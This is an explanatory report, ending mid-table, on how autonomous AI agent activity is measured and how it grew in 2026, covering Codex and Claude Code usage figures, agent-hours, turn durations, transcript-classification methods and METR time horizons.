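# Growth of autonomous AI agent activity in real deployments

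## What autonomous agent activity is and how it is counted

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, editing files, browsing the web or sending messages, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. The best-documented agents are coding agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The amount of agent activity matters for safety because the number of incidents depends on how often agents act as well as how often an action goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that only 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share held steady while the number of actions grew tenfold, the number of irreversible actions would also grow tenfold.

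### One session, step by step

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent that some customers' invoices carry the wrong date and asks it to fix the bug. The agent searches the project for the code that handles dates, opens three files, runs the existing tests, and runs a short script that reproduces the bug. It stops and asks whether invoices already sent need correcting too. The programmer types "no". The agent changes one file, adds a test for the bug, runs all the tests again, saves the change to the project's history, and reports that it has finished.

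Each use of a tool is one action (engineers say "tool call"). This job has ten actions, six before the question and four after it. A turn is the agent's work from a person's prompt until it stops, so the question splits the job into two turns. The two turns form one session, a connected series of turns in one piece of work.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex agent works. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message without requesting another call, which ends the turn. Because that message may either report success or ask a question, the number of turns is a poor measure of how many jobs were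 completed. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

The invoice bug is a small job compared with what agents typically do in real use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session had about four turns and that each prompt led to around ten actions on average.

The invoice session was interactive because a person prompted the agent as it went. In non-interactive use, a script, a schedule or another program starts the agent. For example, the same company could connect its complaints inbox to the agent so that every complaint about an invoice opened a session automatically. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes setups that turn a backlog or a schedule into continuous work, with a person stepping in only when something fails. Anthropic describes non-interactive use as "a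 substantial share of activity", but left most of it out of its study of sessions because much of it runs inside automated pipelines and Anthropic does not see such sessions from end to end. The most detailed figures on autonomy therefore omit much of the non-interactive use.

The line between agents and chatbots is not sharp. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of Codex, found that 60.3% of Codex turns in one week of June 2026 used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. A count of Codex turns therefore includes a good deal of plain conversation, and a count that omits ChatGPT misses some agent work. Johnston and colleagues add that tool use is an imperfect sign of agency, since a chatbot may call a tool during a simple exchange.

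### What "more autonomous" can mean

People who say agents are becoming more autonomous may mean that more agents are running, that each runs longer before stopping, or that people are less involved in each run. Any of these can happen without the others. The programmer with the invoice bug might open five sessions side by side and still approve every command in all five. A faster model might finish the repair in half the time with nobody watching, which would shorten the measured run without making the agent less independent. The programmer might also switch off approvals and let the same ten actions go through in the same few minutes.

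Each sense needs its own measure. For agents running side by side, Johnston and colleagues count turns in separate conversations that overlap by more than 30 seconds. For the length of a run, Anthropic measures the elapsed time of each turn, but warns that the result reflects a mix of task difficulty, product efficiency and how long users are willing to let the agent work. Human involvement is the hardest to measure. The session record shows when a person approves actions beforehand or watches and interrupts, but a person can also check the finished work a day later in another program, where the agent's developer can't see it.

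None of these is a property of the model alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without the user's involvement. On its account, developers can choose that extent deliberately for a fixed set of capabilities. Its five levels are defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Anthropic attributes autonomy more widely, to the model, the user and the product together. In the invoice session, the model stopped to ask a question, and the user could have interrupted but did not. The product's default settings, as in Claude Code, determine whether each action needs approval unless the user changes them.

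The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. A classifier (a model that assigns labels) rated how much people left to Claude's judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5, in conversations that produced the same kind of output in different products. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in the chat app and Cowork, another Anthropic product for longer tasks. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. The choice of model does not explain the whole gap in ratings. Claude Code sessions run on the most capable models far more often, but when Anthropic compared only conversations that ran on its Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points, compared with 0.37 overall. People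 who use a coding tool to write a blog post are probably unusual, so some of the remaining gap may come from differences between users rather than between products.

Johnston and colleagues make a similar argument about Codex. They argue that adoption depends on more than what the model can do, because use differs greatly among individual customers, outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff even when the same model is available to all three. OpenAI's staff have no limits on use and many colleagues to learn from.

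### Who can see what

A developer can observe agent activity most fully in its own product. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from the first prompt to the last action, but it sees much less of what customers build on its API, the programming interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. API traffic covers thousands of customers, but it arrives as separate requests, and Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which ones belong to the same session. Bolin's account of Codex helps explain why. Each request the program sends contains the whole conversation so far and no reference to the previous request. If a customer had built the invoice agent, Anthropic could have examined each of the ten actions and the text that led up to it, but could not have said with confidence that they were all part of one job.

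It also could not have shown whether the invoices were real. Anthropic suspects that many of the most alarming actions in its API sample, such as apparent data theft, came from security tests. Bolin notes that OpenAI does not store the data of customers who opt for "zero data retention", so their traffic leaves even less of a record.

Because the API sample consists of single actions, it also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. If nine agents each send one email and a tenth agent makes 91 edits to a program, 91% of the actions are programming, even though nine of the ten agents only sent email. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample reflects the volume of agent activity better than it reflects how many agents people have deployed for each purpose.

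People outside the AI companies have to rely on public data, such as business spending, public code and the token traffic that some intermediaries publish (tokens are the units of text that models read and write). Coding agents often sign their changes as co-author or leave configuration files behind, and researchers can count these marks. Anthropic points out that this count will be too low, since plenty of agent work carries no mark. Some researchers have more direct records of AI use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of the same people's use of AI tools. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, analysed the Claude Code transcripts of seven of its own staff in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from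 coding agents* (2026).

Nearly all the main figures therefore come from the companies that sell the agents. The Next Web pointed out that every statistic in the Codex study comes from a firm with a financial reason to promote the product. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, two of them as paid contractors. The numbers may still be correct, but no outsider can recompute them, and a seller has reason to publish figures that show fast growth and careful users.

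Outside researchers have been given partial access to company usage data once. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, in the spring of 2026 the company let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford investigate their own questions using samples of about 250,000 conversations each, and Anthropic had no say over their conclusions. The researchers received categories and percentages but never saw a conversation. The samples excluded data from business-plan and API customers, which is where one would look for agents running without a person present.

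### How a model reads transcripts that people do not

Users tell these systems private things, and there are far too many transcripts for anyone to read, so the companies have a model read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. The model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, with instructions to leave out anything private. If the question is what task the user is working on, the answer for the invoice session might be "fix a date error in billing software". A second program turns each answer into a string of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses these to group the answers. The system discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain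 private details. For multiple-choice questions, the system just tallies the answers. OpenAI's study of Codex also relied on automated classifiers, and researchers did not read the messages.

Researchers disagree about how private this is. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the groups from a test on 5,000 conversations, but they offer no formal guarantee. A 2026 paper by outside researchers is titled *CLIOPATRA: Extracting Private Information from LLM Insights*. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the 2026 pilot's data and failed.

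In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 artificial transcripts whose topics they knew, and it identified the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against extending this result to judgments of how a model behaved or how a user felt, which the tests did not cover. It also lists ways the method can go wrong. A model that must give an answer for every conversation will give one even without evidence. If it is asked to find a problem, it finds one, and the summary then tends to make the problem sound worse. Results also depend on how a question is worded, and Anthropic withdrew one whole set of results from the Oxford group because it suspected a badly phrased question. Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can open the transcripts to check.

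When Anthropic checked its classifier by hand, the labels saying no human was involved in an action were nearly always right, but the classifier sometimes labeled an action as involving a human when none was. Its estimates of human involvement are therefore upper limits. Labels that can be checked against automatic logs are better supported. In Anthropic's study of expertise, the logs showed changed lines in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier marked as creating or changing code. Logs don't show whether the user considered a session successful or who made the important decisions, and Anthropic concedes that some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the standard. METR had only 34 known answers against which to check the model that estimated how long tasks would take a person. Clock times and token counts are more reliable than any of these judgments.

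A classifier that makes the same errors every month can still reveal a trend if the mix of users stays the same, but it often doesn't. A change in the mix can shift an average even if nobody's behaviour changes, which is called a composition effect. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suggests that the new users are one reason the product's longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The same influx could keep an average flat even if every established user delegated a little more each month. Detecting that increase would require a study that follows the same users over time.

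## How many agents run, and for how many hours

An agent-hour is one hour of running time by one agent. Three agents each running for an hour make three agent-hours, as does one agent running for three hours. A count of users can't replace this measure, because it counts someone who asked one question all week the same as someone who kept five agents busy all week.

Agent-hours measure how long agents run, which differs from both the time a person spends at the keyboard and the time a person would have needed to do the work. Suppose the programmer with the invoice bug spends ten minutes writing prompts for three sessions, and each agent then works unattended for an hour. The agents have run for three agent-hours. If each job would have taken an experienced programmer four hours, they have replaced twelve hours of human work, assuming that someone would otherwise have done it. With a model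 twice as fast, the agents would do the same work in one and a half agent-hours. So as models get faster, agent-hours grow more slowly than the work that agents do.

The total is the product of three factors:

agent-hours = active users × agents per user × hours per agent

Because the factors multiply, moderate growth in each produces large growth in total agent-hours. If the number of users doubles and each user runs 50% more agents for 50% longer, the total rises 4.5-fold.

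The identity is exact only if "hours per agent" means total running time divided by the total number of agents. Averaging hours by user instead makes the total too low, because people who run many agents also tend to run them for longer. Suppose one user runs one agent for an hour and another runs five agents for eight hours each, for a total of 41 agent-hours. Multiplying two users by the average of three agents per user and the average of 4.5 hours gives only 27 agent-hours, about a third too low.

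### Codex users and their agents

OpenAI's study of Codex has data on all three factors, but not in a form that lets us simply multiply them together. Johnston and colleagues compare individual users on personal plans, organisational users on business plans, and OpenAI's own workers. They report that the number of weekly active Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026.

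That growth started from a small share of users. Fewer than 1% of individuals who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex. The share was 17.3% among organisational users, and nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex.

More than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents running at once at some point in a given week. In the week before 11 June, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organisational users never ran more than one agent at a time, and most of the others peaked at two. By contrast, only 10.7% of OpenAI's staff kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% reached five or more.

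All of these figures are peaks. Someone who ran five agents at once for a minute and one agent for the rest of the week counts as running five. Using peaks for "agents per user" in the identity would therefore overstate the total, possibly by a lot.

### Running time at OpenAI

Johnston and colleagues measure running time by adding up how long each user's agents were active in a day. Overlapping turns count separately, so one person's total can exceed 24 hours. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex that day had it running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, employees had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, an increase of nearly 88% since 7 April.

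*How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI's public summary of the study, puts the 99th percentile at "more than 60 hours", which is consistent with the paper's more precise figure of 71 hours. Sixty agent-hours a day equals 2.5 agents running round the clock, or 7.5 agents running through an eight-hour working day. Seventy-one hours equals about three agents round the clock, or nine during working hours. A person who spent an eight-hour day only watching those agents could give each agent-hour less than seven minutes of attention.

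This measure of running time is approximate. The researchers include gaps of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses and remove longer ones, which often mean that the agent is paused or waiting for the user. The measure therefore counts some waiting as running time, such as the 20 minutes a user takes to answer an agent's question. It also excludes some time when the agent's job is under way, such as the 40 minutes a test takes to return a result. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

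These figures also don't give a total for OpenAI, because that requires the mean, which can't be calculated from a median and a 99th percentile. If 99 people each ran 2.5 agent-hours a day and one person ran 71, that one person would account for 22% of the total. The real distribution is smoother, but a small group could still account for much of the activity while the typical user's activity changes little.

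Running time is also growing outside OpenAI, from a much lower level. Over the study period, daily running time at the 99th percentile rose by about 25% among organisational users and about 50% among individual users. The number of users grew far more over the first half of the year, so most of the growth in Codex's agent-hours outside OpenAI probably came from new users. This is only a guess, because the heaviest 1% of users may not be representative of the rest.

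### Weekly users after June

The study's data end in June. After that, the public evidence consists of user milestones that OpenAI announced or the press reported. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) gives the last clear count for Codex alone. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅, collects the summer's announcements, and IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) covers the figure that OpenAI gave at its developer conference in September.

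| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| 21 July | about 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 虎嗅 |
| around 21 August | about 20 million | Accounts differ (see below) | 虎嗅 |
| end of September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | IT之家 |

In July, OpenAI began counting Codex users together with users of ChatGPT Work, a separate part of the ChatGPT app meant for long office tasks with many steps, so these figures don't show a sevenfold rise in Codex use in four months. Sources differ on what the August figure covers. The head of Codex said that Codex had passed 20 million active users, while internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC gave about 20 million for the company's coding and work agents together. 虎嗅 concludes that a separate number of Codex users is now hard to establish.

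Extending Codex's earlier growth gives a rough sense of how much of the rise comes from the wider product. Fivefold growth in five months, continued for another four, would have taken Codex from 5 million users to about 18 million by the end of September, roughly half of the announced 35 million. But OpenAI also said in June that weekly users had grown more than sixfold since the desktop app came out in February. Extending that pace gives about 30 million, which would leave little of the total attributable to ChatGPT Work. The reported total is thus consistent with Codex keeping up its earlier pace, and also with a marked slowdown in Codex that the addition of Work has hidden.

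The starting point is also uncertain. *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), another 虎嗅 article, reports about 600,000 weekly Codex users at the beginning of 2026, which would make the rise to June more than eightfold. It also reports that weekly users stayed below one million in the first quarter. That is hard to reconcile with the other article's figure of more than three million weekly developers at the start of April, unless use tripled within days or the two figures count different things. "At least fivefold" is the safer description of growth in the first half of the year.

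Later counts may be even harder to compare. OpenAI plans to move Work's abilities into ordinary chat and keep Codex separate, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If some of them are counted as agent users only because these abilities moved into chat, the number of agent users could jump without a comparable increase in agent-hours.

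Even a clean user count would give only one of the factors that determine total agent-hours. People who arrive through a general-purpose app probably run fewer agents for less time than the programmers who came first, which would make agent-hours grow more slowly than the number of users. But the heaviest users were adding hours quickly in the spring, and the available data don't show which effect is stronger.

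### Has Claude Code slowed down?

While the OpenAI counts were doubling, reports appeared that Claude Code had stalled. 虎嗅 cites TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm, which estimated that Claude Code's revenue grew by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August while Codex's grew by 20.8%. Revenue doesn't directly measure users or agent-hours. A subscriber on a fixed monthly plan can run more agents, up to the plan's limits, without paying more.

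The estimate for Codex is especially indirect. TickerTrends estimated OpenAI's revenue from business customers and assumed that 45% of it came from Codex. Because that share is fixed, the 20.8% is the estimated growth rate of OpenAI's whole business segment. The Claude Code estimate has a firmer basis, since TickerTrends extrapolated it from Anthropic's disclosure in February that the product's revenue was running at more than $2.5 billion a year. Even so, four weeks is a short period for measuring growth. The Claude Code estimate rose only from $14.3 billion to $14.5 billion between 6 July and 3 August, then jumped to $15.1 billion in a single week.

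Some kind of slowdown is still plausible. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, then rose by 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion, a figure the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That revenue covers the whole company, including the models it sells to other firms. Growth of 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple it in a year, and growth of 5.2% every four weeks would nearly double Claude Code's revenue. The reports describe slower growth, but none of them is evidence that Claude Code's agents are running for fewer hours.

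Among more than 200 companies followed by the analytics firm Weave, the number of active Claude Code users tripled in the first half of 2026, even as the cost per user more than doubled. This is the only evidence about users, and it predates the slowdown.

The most frequently quoted figure for hours, from Anthropic's study of expertise, is that Claude Code users "spend an average of 20 hours per week using the tool". The wording suggests people's time, but it could also mean the time that sessions stay open or the combined running time of a user's agents. A programmer who starts four agents, leaves them running for five hours and then reads the results has used 20 agent-hours and perhaps one hour of their own time.

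虎嗅 treats the 20 hours a week as time spent by people and takes it as a sign that the product is close to saturation, since a working week has only so many hours. If the figure measures agents' running time instead, that argument fails, because one person can run many agents at once. The figure also can't safely be compared with the 2.5 hours a day at OpenAI. That is a median for interactive running time on one day, whereas the 20 hours is a weekly average that a few very heavy users could pull up. The 20-hour figure should not be used to calculate agent-hours until it is clear what it measures.

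### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published a count of its agents running at the same time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives "over 30,000" for the whole company. If Mint's narrower description is right, the count excludes any agents on Anthropic's other platforms.

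If 30,000 agents were running at all times, they would total 720,000 agent-hours a day, or about 22 million in August. Codex would reach the same daily total if 288,000 people each ran it for 2.5 hours, the median at OpenAI.

Another figure in the same disclosure allows a rough check. Anthropic said its monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Dividing that by 22 million agent-hours gives about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That pace is believable for agents that spend part of their time waiting for tests and experiments to finish. The check assumes that both figures cover the same agents, which may not be true.

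The number looks stranger relative to the company's size. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over twelve months, which implies a workforce of somewhat more than 5,000. Averaged over all employees, the agent-hours come to well over 100 per person per day. At OpenAI in June, even the 99th percentile was about 71.

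Use was growing fast in the two months between the figures, but that growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Johnston and colleagues exclude agents that run as part of a script, and Anthropic's count may well include them. It may also include agents that are waiting for something, or agents started by other agents. If so, much of the agent activity inside an AI laboratory happens without a particular person prompting it, and a study of interactive sessions would miss it.

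Neither laboratory resembles an ordinary workplace. OpenAI gave its staff unlimited use of Codex and ran training sessions to spread it across departments. The share of employees using it rose from roughly 40% in August 2025 to nearly 98%. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that the study does not address whether the company encouraged or rewarded this use. The article also notes that Meta introduced a leaderboard of AI use by team, which gives employees a reason to run agents even when the work doesn't need them.

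Agent hours also depend on the type of work. Much of a laboratory's work is programming and running experiments on computers, which agents can do without waiting for anyone. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. A hospital or a building firm has far less work of this kind, so multiplying the laboratories' agent hours per employee by the number of office workers in a country would give a meaningless total.

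But laboratories don't necessarily account for most of the total. If all 35 million weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work ran an agent for an average of nine minutes a week, they would produce about 750,000 agent-hours a day, slightly more than the few thousand very heavy users of Anthropic's internal platform.

### What the counts leave out

No company or research group appears to publish a count of agent-hours for the whole industry, and the published figures do not add up to one. OpenAI's running times cover only Codex, and Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents covers one internal platform. Programming tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot use Claude through Anthropic's API, so figures for Claude Code do not include their agents.

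The largest known gap in these figures is non-interactive use. OpenAI's running times and Anthropic's session figures both omit it, and Anthropic calls finding a way to measure it a priority. If non-interactive agents account for 20% of all agent-hours, the true total is 1.25 times the interactive total. If they account for 50%, it is twice the interactive total, and at 80% it is five times.

The gap can also distort growth rates. If interactive agent-hours doubled in a year while the non-interactive share of all agent-hours rose from 20% to 50%, total agent-hours would grow 3.2-fold, but a researcher who could see only interactive sessions would report a doubling. If the non-interactive share were falling, the researcher would overstate growth, but cheap scheduled agents and automated pipelines make a rising share more likely.

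New products also make it harder to say when an agent is running. In September OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which are always on and act without a prompt, for example when they notice a change in a user's email or calendar. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had extended them to its $20-a-month plan by December. If being on counts as running, every dot adds 24 agent-hours a day, and 30,000 of them would equal Anthropic's entire internal platform. But a dot that checks a calendar and finds nothing new may work for only a few seconds an hour. A useful count would include only the time when the model is producing output or a tool is working on its behalf.

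## How long agents work without stopping, and how long their tasks are

A total of agent-hours doesn't show whether an agent worked for an hour without a break or stopped sixty times to ask for instructions. Three measures describe the length of agents' work, and people often confuse them because all three are in minutes or hours. Turn duration is the clock time from a person's prompt until the agent stops. Human-equivalent task length is the time an experienced person would need to do the task without AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

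### One job, measured three ways

Suppose the programmer with the invoice bug next asks an agent to move the company's billing records to a new database, which would take an experienced person eight hours. The agent does it correctly in 40 minutes without stopping, so the turn duration is 40 minutes and the human-equivalent task length is eight hours. This job alone isn't enough to determine the model's time horizon, because one success doesn't show how often the model would succeed on other jobs of that length.

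The run could take only ten minutes if the model were four times as fast or the agent split the work among four helper agents working in parallel.

| Measure | Original run | Model four times as fast | Four helpers side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn duration | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Running time of all agents | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Human-equivalent task length | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
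| Time horizon | Unknown from one job | Same, if success rates stay the same | Same, if success rates stay the same |

In both cases turn duration falls by three quarters, even though the programmer delegates the same work and supervises it no more closely. A turn can also become longer without anyone delegating more, for example when tests run slowly. If the agent had stopped halfway to ask which date format to keep, the 40-minute turn would have become two 20-minute turns.

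Human-equivalent length is also ambiguous, because it depends on who does the task. METR times skilled professionals who are new to the project, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had maintained a billing system for years might finish an eight-hour job on it in three.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a four-hour horizon would usually finish a task that takes a person four hours in much less time. Even specialists confuse the two measures. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* infers from METR's earlier finding, that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, that agents will be able to run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. METR explicitly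 rejects this reading.

### Turn durations in Claude Code

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns in interactive Claude Code use. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the previous few months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

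The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise as a near doubling of the longest "autonomous work sessions", but a session can contain many turns and so last far longer than any one of them.

Anthropic points out that turn duration rose smoothly across model releases. It argues that duration should have jumped with each launch if better models were the only cause. It suggests that heavy users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

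The smoothness is weak evidence against a large role for the models. The chart shows a seven-day average, and users don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, so a launch would affect the data gradually over days or weeks. A better model can also finish some jobs sooner while making longer jobs feasible, and these effects partly cancel out. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, says the same data show a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, which would suggest that at least one release mattered.

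The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic points to an influx of new users and to the end of the holidays, when people may have returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

The influx of new users alone could lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length considerably. Suppose the new users ran as many turns as the established users, but no long ones. The share of turns over 45 minutes would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and the new 99.9th percentile would equal the old 99.8th, even though established users ran just as many long turns as before.

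Turn duration peaked in early January, at the end of the holidays. If holiday hobby projects explain why it was higher then than in February, they may also explain some of the increase since October.

### Later figures from outside Anthropic

Jellyfish, which published the mistaken prediction about four-hour runs, also has more recent data on turn duration. Jellyfish Research analysed Claude Code activity logs from the firm's customers through late April 2026. The median turn lasted one minute, the 95th percentile was eight minutes, the 99th was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. Unlike Anthropic, Jellyfish doesn't sell the agent, but it does sell software that measures the work of engineering teams, so it benefits when customers believe that their use of AI needs measuring.

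The last figure is about twice Anthropic's January peak, but the two firms' definitions differ too much for the difference to show growth. Jellyfish Research measures turns in whole minutes and counts even the shortest as one minute. Its one-minute median is therefore the lowest possible value and is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

The figures for the longest runs include time when the agent is idle. In a small sample of very long runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish, and another that only repeated a scheduled check every ten minutes. The firm's customers are companies, whereas Anthropic's data cover all interactive users. Jellyfish also did not separate scripted runs from those that a person started.

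The output of these turns also suggests that they included a lot of waiting. Turns in the longest 0.1% produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as turns in the shortest 90%, but they lasted around 94 minutes or more, while the median turn lasted about one minute. The longest turns therefore probably produced fewer commits per minute of clock time than short turns did, although Jellyfish Research describes the gains from them as more than proportional.

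Jellyfish Research also attributes longer runs to newer models, especially Claude Opus 4.7, but its chart gives this only limited support. The 99.9th percentile run length for Opus 4.6 stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90, within the older model's range. The first people to try a new model often have the most demanding tasks, so the temporary peak may be due to the mix of early users.

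### How large are the tasks people hand over?

In OpenAI's study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues measured the size of users' requests by having a small model, gpt-5-mini, read conversations and estimate how many minutes of hands-on work each request would have taken an experienced person without AI. They told the model to ignore waiting time and the agent's own running time.

OpenAI reports that in May 2026, 80.6% of the sampled users made at least one request for work that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for requests over one hour and 25.6% for requests over eight hours, up from 35.4% and 2.1% in December 2025. The eight-hour share therefore rose about twelvefold from December. Johnston and colleagues also describe the rise as nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

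These shares come from a random 0.1% sample of individual accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train its models on their data. The sample excludes business customers and OpenAI's staff.

The phrase "at least one request" also makes large tasks sound more common than they may be. Someone who sends one eight-hour request and 99 trivial ones in a month counts the same as someone who sends nothing but eight-hour requests. Suppose every user sends n requests a month, and each request has the same chance p of being an eight-hour job. Then the share of users who send at least one such request is:

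share = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If users send 20 requests a month and each has a 1.5% chance of being large, about 26% of users will send at least one large request that month. At 100 requests a month, a 0.3% chance gives the same share. The typical request could therefore be very small. Johnston and colleagues also find that large requests cluster at the start of a conversation. The first turn was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, which suggests that people hand over the main job and then ask for smaller corrections.

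The same formula gives a rough test of whether requests became larger or people just sent more of them. If the mix of requests had stayed the same, each user would have had to send about 2.8 times as many for the one-hour share to rise from 35.4% to 70.2%, which is plausible for a product whose users were becoming more active. Under the same assumption, the eight-hour rise would have required about 14 times as many requests per user. These multiples are approximate because real users differ from one another, but the gap between them suggests that some people did start asking for much larger jobs.

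That conclusion depends on the model's estimates. To check them, Johnston and colleagues ran the same classifier on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, so they separate easy problems from hard ones fairly well. But a correlation doesn't test whether the times themselves are right. If the model doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but every task of more than four hours would count as more than eight.

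The estimates tended to be longer than the solvers' times, which Johnston and colleagues attribute partly to competitive programmers being unusually fast. Contest problems are also self-contained puzzles, so they are a poor test of estimates for jobs that take a full working day. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

METR and the Codex classifier also count groups of short tasks differently. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. The Codex classifier is instructed to use the total hands-on time, so a request to reformat 100 independent files at five minutes each would count as more than eight hours.

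The estimates are based on what people asked for, and the classifier did not assess whether the agent succeeded. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reports the 70.2% as the share of users who made a request "estimated to save" more than an hour of human work, but a failed request would not save that time.

### How often longer tasks succeed

For the January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from the Claude chat app and a million records of API traffic, all from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and judged whether the task had succeeded. Anthropic then averaged the results for each type of task, using the categories in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs.

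In the API data, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. A fitted straight line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. The success rate fell much more slowly in the chat app, and Anthropic extrapolates that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours. This is probably because a person in a conversation splits a large job into steps and corrects mistakes along the way. Each API record contains only one prompt and one response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer job.

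Small errors in judging success would move the 50% points a long way because the lines slope so gently. The API line falls by about three percentage points per additional hour, so if Claude overestimated its success rate by five points, the 50% point would move from 3.5 hours to about two. The chat line falls by only about one point per hour, so the same error would move its 50% point by around five hours.

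Users also choose which tasks to give agents. If they avoid tasks they expect the agent to fail, the success rate will be higher than on a random set of tasks of the same length. Anthropic notes that a better model might not raise the measured success rate at all, because users may give it harder versions of the same work.

### What METR's time horizons measure

METR avoids this selection problem by giving every model the same set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it measures length by paying skilled people to do the task and averaging the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

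GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% success rate, is about two hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

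| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

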